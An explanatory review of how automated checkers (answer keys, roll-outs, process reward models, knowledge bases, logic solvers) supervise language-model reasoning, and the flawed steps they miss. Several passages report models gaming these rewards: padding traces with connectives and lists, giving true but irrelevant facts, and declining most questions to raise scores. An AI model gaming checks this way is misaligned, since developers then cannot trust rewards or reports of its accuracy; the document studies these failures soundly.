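# Automated checkers as weak supervision for model reasoning, and the errors they miss

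## Reasoning traces, automated checkers and weak supervision

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually work through a hard question in writing before they answer it. This written work is called a reasoning trace, and researchers divide it into steps, often one per line or paragraph. Developers care whether the reasoning is right because people rely on it and because developers train models on it. People can't read every step a model writes during training, so programs do most of the judging. Some compare the final answer with an answer key, some look up claims in a database of facts, and some pass steps to logic software. A checker, which many papers call a "verifier", is any automatic procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a trace or a step.

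Suppose a model has to write 16/64 in lowest terms and produces this trace:

1. The digit 6 appears in both the numerator and the denominator.
2. Cancelling the 6 from each leaves 1/4.
3. The numbers 1 and 4 have no common factor, so the answer is 1/4.

The answer is right because 64 is four times 16, but step 2 is wrong because it cancels a digit shared by the top and bottom of the fraction rather than a common factor. The same method would incorrectly turn 16/65 into 1/5. A program that compares only the final answer with the answer key accepts the trace because both give 1/4.

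Developers who train a model on that program's verdict are using an outcome reward, which depends only on the final answer. A process reward depends on the steps, and a good one would penalise step 2. Process rewards often come from a process reward model, a second model that developers train to score each step of a trace.

Traces like this one are common on hard problems. In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the earliest error in twelve open models' solutions to mathematics problems. Among solutions with a right final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% for grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% for competition problems (MATH), and 32.2% and 51.8% for two sets of Olympiad-level problems (OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH). These counts include unwarranted assumptions and missing justifications as well as false calculations. Much stronger models have appeared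 since 2024, so the percentages are dated, but the share rose with difficulty for every model in the study.

### Why step labels are scarce

The direct remedy is to have people label each step. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) did this and released PRM800K, which contains 800,000 human labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions. Later that year, *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced the human labellers with an automatic sampling procedure. Much of the later work on process reward models builds on one of these two papers.

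Human labels are expensive because the work needs skill, and skilled people disagree. Zheng and colleagues recruited annotators with doctoral-level mathematics and gave them reference solutions. Three annotators read each solution, and the team added a fourth and a fifth if the first three did not agree. The team discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed on the earliest error, which removed about 30% of solutions. Even among the flawed Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three annotators had all agreed on only 47.8%. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a newer benchmark in science and logic, had a discard rate of about 15%, but under a looser rule that required only two of three annotators to agree.

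Part of the disagreement probably comes from the task itself, since two competent readers can differ over how much justification a step needs. Steps after the first mistake are even harder to label. If a model computes x = 2 where x should be 3, its later algebra may be valid and still give a wrong answer. Both PRM800K and ProcessBench avoid this problem by stopping at the first error.

The automatic alternative, which Math-Shepherd made popular, is the Monte Carlo roll-out. To label step *r* of a trace, a program gives a model the problem and the trace up to and including step *r*, and has the model finish the solution *n* times. It then counts how many of the *n* continuations reach the known right answer:

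q = (number of continuations that end in the right answer) / n

The fraction q can be used directly as a "soft" label. Math-Shepherd's "hard" label is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

The method fails on the 16/64 trace because step 2 already contains the value 1/4. Almost any continuation will therefore end in 1/4, and the digit-cancelling step will get a label at or near the maximum. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue that such errors arise because roll-outs estimate the chance of future success from a given point, whereas a step label should record whether the step is correct. Conversely, a correct step in a hard problem gets a low label if the model that writes the continuations is too weak to finish from there.

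Sampling more continuations does not reliably improve the labels. Wang, Li and colleagues compared their hard labels with human labels on 160 steps from GSM8K and found 86% accuracy with four continuations per step. Accuracy then fell as they sampled more, probably because each extra continuation is another chance to reach the right answer from a wrong step. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) points out that models that revise their own work make the labels noisier, because they can correct a mistake in a later step, and the wrong step then gets a good label. Sampling also takes a lot of computing time. In the same paper, labelling nearly a million steps with eight continuations each took about 23,040 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, or more than two and a half years on a single chip.

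The noise carries over into the models trained on these labels. Zhang and colleagues trained one process reward model on 860,000 samples with roll-out labels and another on 264,000 samples from PRM800K, which has human labels. They scored both on ProcessBench, where the F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on correct ones. The roll-out model averaged 40.1 and the human-label model 56.5, despite its smaller training set. Roll-out labels did better on the grade-school problems (74.0 against 68.2), so the noise appears to do harm mainly on harder problems. The gap was widest on solutions that reach the right answer through a wrong step. Of 259 such cases from Omni-MATH, a model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels caught 1.2%. The model trained on PRM800K caught 28.2%, which is far better but still too low to rely on.

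### Weak supervision and its three defects

Machine-learning researchers call training on cheap but defective labels weak supervision. In *A Brief Introduction to Weakly Supervised Learning*, Zhou distinguishes three defects, with examples from image recognition. Labels are incomplete when only some of the images have one, coarse (Zhou's word is "inexact") when they describe a whole image and not each object in it, and inaccurate when some are wrong, for instance because an annotator was tired. Zhou adds that the defects often occur together. Wang, Niu and Sugiyama (2026) still use the same division in *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning*.

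Reasoning checkers have different combinations of these defects. In the table, a knowledge base is a store of facts that software can search, a solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together, and a proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language.

| Checker | Incomplete? | Coarse? | Inaccurate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an answer key | Yes: it needs a known answer | Yes: one verdict covers the whole trace | Rarely about the answer, often about the steps |
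| Knowledge-base look-up | Yes: many true facts have no entry | Partly: it tests claims, not the inferences between them | Sometimes: entries can be false or out of date |
| Solver or proof assistant | Yes: many steps have no formal translation | No, if it checks each step | Rarely about the formula, sometimes about the step behind it |
| Monte Carlo roll-outs | Yes: they need a known answer | No: each step gets a label | Often |
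| Process reward model | No: it can score any step | No | Often: it learns the errors in its labels and adds its own |

Whether a label is accurate depends on what people take it to describe. In the 16/64 trace, the label "correct" is true of the final answer, 1/4, but becomes false when a training method applies it to each of the three steps.

### Valid arguments, true premises and entailment

A step in a trace can fail because it starts from something false or because its conclusion does not follow. Logicians separate these failures by calling an argument valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are all true. "All metals float on water; iron is a metal; so iron floats on water" is valid, although its first premise is false. "Some metals stick to magnets; iron is a metal; so iron sticks to magnets" is invalid, although its premises and conclusion are true. If copper replaces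 iron, the premises stay true but the conclusion becomes false. The 16/64 trace has the same defect, since its pattern of inference happens to give a true conclusion in that case but can give a false one in another.

An argument is sound if it is valid and its premises are true, and a trace is sound if every step meets both conditions. A knowledge base can be used to reject a false premise, such as that all metals float, but not to check whether a conclusion follows from its premises. A solver can check that, but not whether the premises are true.

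Entailment is the relation that makes an argument valid: premises entail a conclusion when it must be true whenever they are true. "Anna has three sisters" entails "Anna has a sister". Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, who use solvers and proof assistants to label training data, give a small example of how software tests for it. The premises are "if A then B", "if B then C" and "A", and the question is whether they entail C. They do. Now take a trace that says so in two steps:

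1. From "if A then B" and "A", infer B.
2. From "B" and "if A then B", infer C.

The final verdict is right, but step 2 uses the premise "if A then B" when it needed "if B then C". To test a step, the solver looks for a case where the step's premises are true and its conclusion is false. Step 1 infers B from "if A then B" and A, and no such case exists, so the step is valid. Step 2 infers C from "if A then B" and B. Both premises hold whenever B is true, even if C is false, so C does not follow. Checking each step therefore catches an error that checking only the final verdict would miss.

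A solver that tests only for entailment will accept any conclusion from a step whose premises contradict each other. For example, "x is greater than 3" and "x is less than 2" together entail "x is 7", because no value of x makes both premises true, so there is no case in which they hold and the conclusion fails. Such an entailment is vacuously true, meaning that it holds only because its conditions can never be met.

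### False positives, false negatives and precision

A false positive is a flawed step or trace that the checker accepts, and a false negative is a sound one that it rejects. Precision is the share of accepted items that are good, so it depends on what "good" means. An answer key with no mistakes has 100% precision if "good" means a right answer. If it means sound reasoning, the ProcessBench counts imply that the key's precision is 96.5% on GSM8K but only 48.2% on Omni-MATH, because experts found a wrong step in the rest of the solutions with right answers.

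A checker's precision, the share of accepted traces whose reasoning is sound, can fall during training. Suppose that 60% of a model's traces are sound, and that the checker accepts 90% of the sound traces and 20% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 traces, it accepts 54 sound ones and 8 flawed ones, so its precision is 54/62, or 87%. Now suppose that training changes the flawed traces so that the checker accepts 60% of them, while the other figures stay the same. It then accepts 24 flawed traces, and its precision drops to 54/78, or 69%. The overall acceptance rate rises from 62% to 78%, so someone who tracked only that rate would think the model's reasoning had improved, although still only 60% of its traces are sound.

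Precision also depends on what share of the traces a checker receives are sound. If its acceptance rates stayed the same, the same checker would have a precision of only 53% (0.18/0.34) on harder problems where 20% of traces are sound. Precision measured on easy problems therefore cannot be assumed to hold on hard ones.

### From verdicts to rewards

Checkers' verdicts change a model mainly through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program sets the reward for each output. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) credits the name to Lambert and colleagues. In a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several responses to the same problem, and the checker gives each one a reward, typically 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. Each response's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the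 group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If the checker accepts two responses out of eight, the average is 0.25, each accepted response scores about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from the group. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) explains that every token (a word or fragment of a word) gets the score of the response it belongs to. So if one of the two accepted responses is the 16/64 trace, its digit-cancelling step receives the same +1.73 as the steps of a sound solution. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) notes that GRPO amplifies false positives along with everything else the checker accepts.

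## Checking claims against a knowledge base

Developers use knowledge bases to catch traces that start from something false. Suppose a model writes "The Danube flows through Vienna, and Vienna is the capital of Austria" on its way to an answer. A program can check that sentence in four steps:

1. It splits the text into claims that can each be true or false alone: "the Danube flows through Vienna" and "Vienna is the capital of Austria".
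2. It matches each name to an entry in the base, so that "Vienna" means the Austrian city and not the town in Virginia.
3. It looks for the claimed fact. A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), so the program searches for (Vienna, capital of, Austria). If the base is a collection of text, such as Wikipedia or the web, the program retrieves passages and a language model judges whether they support the claim.
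4. It returns a verdict for each claim: supported, contradicted or not found.

Each step can fail, including splitting the text into claims. Most current systems use a splitting method derived from FActScore (2023), which broke biographies into single facts. VeriScore (2024) extends the method to other subjects and extracts only claims that evidence could settle. The splitting is still unstable. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) ran VeriScore twice on the same responses and got identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

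*Comprehensive Evaluation for a Large Scale Knowledge Graph Question Answering Service* (2025) gives examples of matching and look-up problems in a working system. The query "Who won Paris" could refer to the Paris Masters tennis tournament or the Paris–Roubaix cycle race. The graph had no relation for the number of cells in the human body, and no date for the 2026 Oscars because the organisers had not yet published one.

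An argument can be misleading even when every claim in it is true and every look-up succeeds. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Correctness* that fact-checking often misses logical errors, especially when a model combines facts in a new way.

### The "not found" verdict

A program can find support for a claim in a knowledge graph more easily than it can contradict one. A program that finds (Vienna, capital of, Austria) can reject "Vienna is the capital of Hungary" only if it also has a rule that a city is the capital of at most one country. No such rule limits the number of cities on a river. If the graph lists only Vienna and Budapest for the Danube, the program returns "not found" for both the true claim "the Danube flows through Regensburg" and the false claim "the Danube flows through Prague".

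The developer has to decide how to score a "not found" verdict. Suppose 70 of 100 claims are true and 30 are false, and the knowledge base supports 40 of the true ones and contradicts 10 of the false ones. The other 50 claims, 30 true and 20 false, come back as not found. A checker that counts these as false accepts no false claims, but it rejects 30 true ones. A checker that rejects only contradicted claims accepts all 70 true claims but also 20 false ones, so its precision, the share of accepted claims that are true, is 78%. The developer could also leave the 50 claims unlabelled, but then half the claims would provide no supervision.

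Published rewards differ in how they treat claims that the retrieved evidence neither supports nor contradicts. VeriScore gives a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, give a reward of 1 unless the retrieved documents contradict something in the response, so a claim that no document mentions is not penalized. They also drop training prompts for which they retrieved fewer than three documents, which should reduce the number of claims that pass because evidence is missing.

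How a checker scores claims it cannot find in the knowledge base matters more once a model trains on the verdicts. If the checker marks these claims false, training rewards the model for keeping to well-documented subjects. If the checker ignores them, training can reward the model for inventing details too obscure for any source to contradict.

### Missing and outdated entries

How often a true claim is marked "not found" depends on the knowledge base, and the measured rates are high. *Less but Sufficient* (2026) found that in CWQ, a set of questions that each require several facts, the graph supplied with the question did not reach any accepted answer for 683 of 3,531 test questions (19.3%). Each graph is an extract prepared for its question, so the full graph may contain some of the missing facts.

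Amatya and colleagues checked the same claims from model-written biographies against web search and against the subject's Wikipedia article. The article supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported. For an untrained Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the share of supported claims was 35.1% with web search and 14.0% with Wikipedia. The ranking of the training methods they were comparing also changed, so a developer could pick a different "most factual" model by changing the source. Part of the shortfall may come from how the program searched rather than from gaps in Wikipedia, since it looked at passages of only 25 words.

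A checker can also misjudge a claim when it has the evidence. Two members of the same team labelled 300 claims by hand from the kind of search results that VeriScore uses. Where the two agreed, 97% of VeriScore's acceptances were correct, but only 65% of its rejections were. A reward based on these verdicts will therefore often penalise supported claims, though it will rarely favour unsupported ones.

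Entries also go out of date. *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025), an audit of question sets built from knowledge graphs, found a set that still named Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru. He left office in 2016, so a model that names the current president would be marked wrong. Some answer keys list only one of several right answers, which also causes correct answers to be marked wrong. The audit rated 98.7% of the answers in the FreeBaseQA set as correct, but found many of its questions overly simple. A single rate for outdated entries would not mean much, because some facts, such as who holds an office, change often, while others, such as birthplaces, never do. *Filling in the Blanks?* (2025), a review of gaps in Wikidata, the graph that volunteers maintain alongside Wikipedia, warns that models built on such a graph may inherit its missing and outdated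 information.

Two knowledge bases can also give different values for the same fact. In an example from *Identifying and Resolving Pitfalls of Knowledge-Based VQA Benchmarks* (2026), the answer key came from Wikidata and gave a range of 112 to 158 days, while the Wikipedia article supplied as evidence gave 131 days. A checker that compares the text rejects the article's figure, while one that compares the quantities accepts it because it lies inside the range.

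### A knowledge graph as a reward: Kansal and Jha

*Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models* (Kansal and Jha, 2026) uses a knowledge graph to reward the reasoning trace itself. The graph draws on the Unified Medical Language System, a standard collection of medical terms and the relations between them. A program follows a path of linked triples through the graph, and a language model writes a four-option medical question around that path. Each question therefore comes with a keyed answer and a list of the facts that are supposed to lead to it.

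The training set had 24,660 questions with paths of one to three links. The test set, ICD-Bench, had 3,675 questions with paths of two to five links, so the longest test paths were longer than any the model had trained on. Kansal and Jha first fine-tuned Qwen3, an open model, on worked solutions to 19,660 of the training questions. They then applied GRPO to the remaining 5,000, with this reward:

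coverage = (path-entity tokens found in the trace) / (all path-entity tokens)

path reward = 1.2 × coverage + 0.3 if at least two tokens match, up to a maximum of 1.5

total reward = path reward + 0.1 for a right answer, or − 1 for a wrong one

A penalty for repetitive text scales the path reward down. A trace that mentions every entity on the path without repeating itself earns 1.2 + 0.3 = 1.5, which is also the maximum, so the cap never comes into play. The possible totals at the extremes are:

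| Path entities in the trace | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| None | 0.1 | −1.0 |

A wrong answer with full coverage therefore receives a higher reward than a right answer with none. GRPO can amplify this small difference. Kansal and Jha sampled only two responses per question. If the wrong answer receives 0.5 and the right one 0.1, the average is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.2, so the wrong answer gets a score of +1 and the right answer −1, the same scores as if the rewards had been far apart. Such pairs are probably rare, since most traces repeat at least some entities from the question.

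A more serious weakness is that the formula counts entities but ignores the relations between them. Suppose the path consists of (metformin, may treat, type 2 diabetes) and (type 2 diabetes, may cause, neuropathy). One trace states both facts correctly. Another states that metformin cannot treat type 2 diabetes and that neuropathy causes the disease. Both traces contain all three entities, so both get a path reward of 1.5. If they end in the same option, their total rewards are also equal.

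The reversed trace passes both of the paper's safeguards. The two-match condition stops a trace from earning the 0.3 bonus with a single word, and the repetition penalty stops it from earning more by repeating itself. Neither tests the direction of a relation, whether the trace denies it, or whether the trace uses the entity in its argument. The formula in the main text, for which the paper gives the constants, can't catch a reversed relation. The paper's pseudocode could, because it extracts whole triples from the trace and verifies them against the path.

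One of the paper's own sample outputs has a related problem. The question concerns a 17-year-old girl with Ewing's sarcoma, a bone cancer, and the keyed answer is that some anabolic steroids can harm a fetus, so she would need contraception. The trained model picks that option, but its trace describes her as "not yet of childbearing age". In fact she is of childbearing age, which is why contraception matters here. The path reward cannot penalise this error. The trace also omits two entities on the path, brain neoplasms and the drug hydroxycarbamide, and it is hard to see why a doctor would need either of them to answer. A path that connects two concepts in a graph is not necessarily the reasoning that a question requires.

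#### Results and what the path reward contributed

After both stages of training, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 83.62% on the test set, compared with 75.95% for a model fine-tuned on solutions to all 24,660 questions without reinforcement learning. Kansal and Jha report that it beat that baseline by 7.5% on four-link questions and 11.1% on five-link questions. On the questions rated hardest, accuracy rose from 48.93% to 56.75%. The model also beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, two leading commercial models of late 2025, on the longer paths.

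Kansal and Jha conclude that the model learned to compose facts, partly because it did best on five-link questions (89.33%). But path length may be a poor measure of how much composing a question needs. The model reached the keyed answer to the Ewing's sarcoma question without the middle of its five-link path, and Kansal and Jha rate a five-link question and a three-link question at opposite ends of their difficulty scale.

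The more important question is how much of the gain came from the graph. Kansal and Jha tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model:

| Training of the 8-billion-parameter model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 70.86% |
| + answer reward (1 or 0) | 79.46% |
| + answer reward (0.1 or −1) | 79.54% |
| + path reward | 79.29% |
| + path reward and answer reward (1 or 0) | 68.03% |
| + path reward and answer reward (0.1 or −1) | 82.20% |
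| + all rewards tested | 55.21% |

Rewarding the answer alone gave most of the improvement. Adding the path reward to the better answer reward raised accuracy by another 2.7 points. The path reward alone worked about as well as the answer reward, even though it does not depend on which option the model chose.

The results of the two combined versions are hard to reconcile. Only differences between rewards matter in GRPO. A right answer is worth 1.0 more than a wrong one under the first scheme and 1.1 more under the second, so the two should train the model almost identically. Their scores were within 0.1 points of each other without the path reward but 14 points apart with it. Chance variation between training runs or some detail of the code that is missing from the formulas could explain this gap. Either way, a 2.7-point advantage is weak evidence that the model learned anything from the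 graph beyond what it learned from the answer key.

#### The rejected "thinking quality" reward

Kansal and Jha also rewarded traces for looking well organised. Half of this "thinking quality" score came from exceeding 20 characters, 30% from words such as "first", "then", "therefore" and "finally", and 20% from numbered lists. A numbered list of empty sentences with the right connectives would score close to the maximum. They report that the reward made traces more readable at first but often led to reward hacking, with reasoning that did not help to reach the answer. They do not report accuracy for this reward alone. The run that combined it with the other rewards scored 55.21%, well below the model they started from, and they dropped the thinking quality reward.

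The path reward is harder to satisfy with empty text because the required words differ from question to question. But it still counts words, so a model that learned to list every medical term near the subject of a question would raise its coverage without reasoning any better. The paper does not report that this happened.

#### One graph for questions, rewards and test

Kansal and Jha drew the training questions, rewards and test questions from the same graph, which they present as a way to keep training and evaluation consistent. As a result, the test cannot expose errors in the graph. If a triple is wrong, a question built on it has a wrong answer key. Training then rewards the model for matching that key, and matching it on a test question built on the same triple is scored as correct.

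They checked for memorisation. The main text describes a strict separation of training and test sets by path and entity, but an appendix explains that individual entities and triples may appear in both. Only 1.0% of test questions shared a full chain of three triples with a training question, and accuracy on those was slightly lower (78.4%) than on questions with no shared triples (82.0%). This is reasonable evidence that the model had not memorised whole paths. It doesn't show whether the answer keys are medically correct, or whether the model had learned patterns specific to the program that generated the questions. On the latter point, the comparison with the fine-tuned baseline is fairer than the one with commercial models, because the baseline was trained on the same kind of question.

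In the paper's opening example, a 58-year-old man has flushing, diarrhoea, an intestinal mass and low levels of antibodies. The question asks for the most likely cause of the low antibodies, and the keyed answer is that he is losing them through the gut because of chronic diarrhoea and "complement hyperactivation", meaning overactivity of a group of immune proteins. But the case also reports normal levels of C3 and C4, two of those proteins. Doctors often take low C3 and C4 as a sign of overactivity, so the normal levels seem to count against the keyed answer. A specialist might be able to reconcile the two, but a model that rejected the keyed answer because of the normal levels would lose a point in training and be marked wrong on the test. Questions written by clinicians without using the graph would better test whether the training improved medical reasoning.

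### Rewards from retrieved evidence

Most work that trains models on fact-checking uses retrieved text instead of a graph, and applies it to long answers such as biographies. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, sped up VeriScore from about two minutes per response to under five seconds so that they could use it during reinforcement learning. For an answer with T claims, of which F have support, their reward is:

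F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ (1 if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0)

The three terms reward precision, detail and relevance, and λ and μ set the weight of the last two. A response in the wrong format gets −1. The program checks only the final answer, so false claims in the reasoning trace do not lower the reward.

The team added the detail and relevance terms because a model can easily raise its precision by giving one safe fact instead of fifty, or by giving true facts about something else. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. Its response described him as an immigration attorney, then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

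They measured the effect of each term by training the same Llama model on different combinations. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
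| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The reward for precision and detail looks best in the first two columns, but it produced the answers that the judge rated lowest. The team found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

Training on precision alone did not shorten the model's answers, although this is a common concern. The "+ 1" in the formula probably helped. An answer with one fully supported claim scores 1/2, while one with ten such claims scores 10/11, so the precision term itself rewards longer answers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses this reward as a baseline, describes the detail and relevance terms as a guard against overly short responses.

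#### Whether models learn to make fewer, vaguer or repeated claims

Amatya and colleagues retrained five factuality methods, including this one, on a single Llama model and found no broad improvement over the untrained model. Their training was limited, with about a tenth of the original steps for the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, so the result does not refute that method's original gains.

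Some methods clearly led models to make fewer claims. FAITH uses short reference answers in its supervised stage, and the average biography shrank from 274 words to 3. It then had the highest precision of any method on biographies, but only 0.4 supported claims per response. KnowRL gives a reward of 2 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining to answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, the average reward for an attempt is 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1, so declining earns more reward whenever p is below two thirds. Several training runs ended with the model declining more than 96% of questions, although this didn't happen with the full published recipe.

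KnowRL's released model reproduced its published gain on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with accuracy rising from 2.00% to 5.71%. But accuracy here is calculated only over the questions the model answered. The share of questions declined rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers out of 500 fell from nine to two.

The evidence on vague and off-topic claims is more mixed. In one run, a model asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez responded that it had no information about him, then described what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for precision. That run omitted the relevance term, but a rerun with the term gave much the same results because the term, weighted at 0.1, can add little to the reward. Irrelevant claims clearly increase this reward, but it is less clear that the short training run taught the model to make more of them. On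 biographies, the average number of supported but irrelevant claims per response was 1.4 before training (12.0 supported claims, 10.6 of them relevant) and 1.1 after. The drop in win rates that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured is better evidence that longer training produces the problem.

Repeating a claim can also raise the score. VeriScore counted "was a community leader" twice for the same person because the extracted claims differed only in "a" and "an". However, Amatya and colleagues did not find that training made models repeat themselves more. When they reran a training method called FactAlign on a small model, the share of responses that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%.

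Chen, Asai and colleagues argue that their all-or-nothing reward is harder to exploit because a model gets no partial credit for adding safe sentences to a response that contains an error. They report a 39.3% relative reduction in the rate of false claims in long answers, with nearly as many correct claims as before. On AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, their model lost 1.4%, compared with 22.8% for one trained on VeriScore. A response that avoids checkable claims would still get the full reward, as would one full of claims that no document mentions. The model seems to have done neither to any great extent. The evaluation counted unsupported claims as errors, although the training reward did not, so inventing more untraceable claims would have raised the measured error rate. Two other precautions may have helped: a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, and a rule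 to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses relevance more directly. It rewards the model for covering a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question, while a separate model scores the truthfulness of its claims. General remarks about garden design would not raise the coverage of a checklist about Diego Suarez. But the checklist is drawn from facts the original model could already recall and verify, so a relevant fact missing from it earns no coverage credit, just as a true claim earns no credit when the knowledge base has no entry for it.

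## Checking steps with a logic solver or proof assistant

Logic software can test whether a step follows from its premises, which a knowledge base cannot do. The step first has to be translated into formulas, a task called autoformalisation that a language model usually does. The software tests the formulas rather than the original sentence, so a mistranslation can lead to a correct verdict on the wrong statement.

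### The refutation test

A solver checks a step by adding the negation of the conclusion to the premises and searching for a way to make them all true together. If there is none, the conclusion follows. The solver uses this method because there may be infinitely many cases in which the premises are true, so it can't go through them all.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, give an example about a person named Charlie. The premises are:

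- birthYear(Charlie) = 2005
- for every person x and year y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x)

The step to check is "Charlie is at most 18 in 2023", or age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 18. Its negation is age(Charlie, 2023) > 18. Substituting Charlie for x and 2023 for y in the second premise gives age(Charlie, 2023) ≤ 2023 − 2005 = 18. This contradicts the negation, so the solver reports that the formulas are unsatisfiable, and the step follows. Without the second premise, nothing would connect Charlie's age to his birth year. The solver could then satisfy the formulas by setting his age to 40, so the step would not follow.

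A fuller version of the test, which Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, set out, also tries the premises alone and the premises with the conclusion itself:

| Can the premises all be true? | With the negated conclusion? | With the conclusion? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | Inconsistent premises |
| Yes | No | Yes | The step follows |
| Yes | Yes | No | The step contradicts the premises |
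| Yes | Yes | Yes | The step is possible but does not follow |

Checking the premises on their own guards against steps that hold vacuously because the premises contradict each other. If the solver runs out of time, returns "unknown" or cannot read the formula, the step stays unresolved.

Feng and colleagues write that their system would report "Charlie is at most 15" as a contradiction, but by the test above it would not. The premises allow Charlie to be 14, which makes the claim true, or 17, which makes it false, so the claim is possible but does not follow. To get a contradiction, the solver would also need a lower limit, such as "a person's age is at least the year minus the birth year, minus one". Charlie would then have to be 17 or 18.

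### VeriCoT

VeriCoT, the system that Feng and colleagues built, applies the test to traces about law, medicine and everyday logic, where many premises are unstated. It keeps a growing set of established statements and handles each step as follows:

1. **Translation.** A language model turns the step into a formula, reusing names such as birthYear from earlier steps. If it needs a new name, it defines one and tries again, up to three times.
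2. **Contradiction test.** The solver Z3 checks whether the established statements rule the step out.
3. **Entailment test.** If the step follows from the established statements, VeriCoT accepts it.
4. **Bridging premise.** Otherwise, a language model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT drops any that contradict the established statements and repeats the entailment test with the rest.
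5. **Judging the premise.** As an option, a language model judges whether the source supports the new premise or, for common sense, whether the premise is acceptable.

In the Charlie example, the rule linking age to birth year is a bridging premise from common sense. According to a later step, a child who is 18 or younger and lives with a parent qualifies for benefits. The age limit in the source document is higher (under 21), so the step follows once VeriCoT has added the document's rule.

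A step that fails gets one of three error verdicts:

- **Contradiction.** A trace about drug delivery claimed that certain channels in cell membranes let large therapeutic molecules through. The established statements limited the channels to molecules of up to 1,000 daltons and put the therapeutic molecules above that weight.
- **Ungrounded.** A trace about a logic puzzle remarked that the mouse eating the tiger was the only case of eating. VeriCoT found no premise that would support this.
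- **Untranslatable.** A trace about tax law mentioned that there "might be jurisdictional implications". VeriCoT's formulas cannot express a mere possibility.

The remark in the puzzle was false, because the text also said that the rabbit eats the dog. But the language model had not extracted that fact as a premise, so the solver had no premise that contradicted the remark. The verdict therefore depends on which parts of the source the language model extracts.

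A trace passes only if none of its steps gets an error verdict. Verdicts on steps after the first error are harder to interpret. VeriCoT's published algorithm leaves contradictory steps out of the established statements but appears to add ungrounded ones, so later steps can pass by relying on an ungrounded step.

#### What the pass rates show

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, on 400 logic puzzles (ProofWriter), 340 biomedical questions (BioASQ) and 367 questions on US tax law (SARA):

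| Test | Traces accepted | Right answers among accepted traces | Right answers among all traces | Traces accepted without generated premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 3.3% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 2.9% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 0.6% |

The paper calls the third column precision, but a trace counts as "good" if its final answer is right, even if its reasoning is unsound. Nobody labelled the steps by hand, so the experiment does not show how many accepted traces were sound.

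VeriCoT's acceptance of a trace was a much better guide to whether the answer was right on the ProofWriter puzzles than on the other datasets. The published figures imply that 60.8% of rejected ProofWriter traces had a right answer, compared with 94.1% of accepted ones. On BioASQ the figures were 80.5% and 84.3%. VeriCoT accepted only about 86 BioASQ traces, so their 2.9-point gain over the accuracy of all traces could easily be due to chance. The 7-point gain on SARA is also uncertain, because it is based on about 56 accepted traces. ProofWriter suits a solver best, since its puzzles consist of short facts and explicit rules.

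Most accepted traces needed generated premises. Without them, VeriCoT accepted about 13 traces on ProofWriter, 10 on BioASQ and 2 on SARA, with precision of 100%, 57.1% and 50.0% respectively. The last two precision figures are unreliable because they come from so few traces. The result shows that ordinary reasoning leaves a lot unstated. It also means that a language model supplied part of the argument in nearly every trace that passed, and a premise added to bridge a gap can make a bad step pass.

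The language-model judge rated the premises as follows:

| Share of premises | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the source, and supported by it | 96.4% | 87.3% | 93.5% |
| From common sense, and acceptable | 90.5% | 93.0% | 83.9% |
| From common sense, and necessary for the step | 77.4% | 81.1% | 77.0% |

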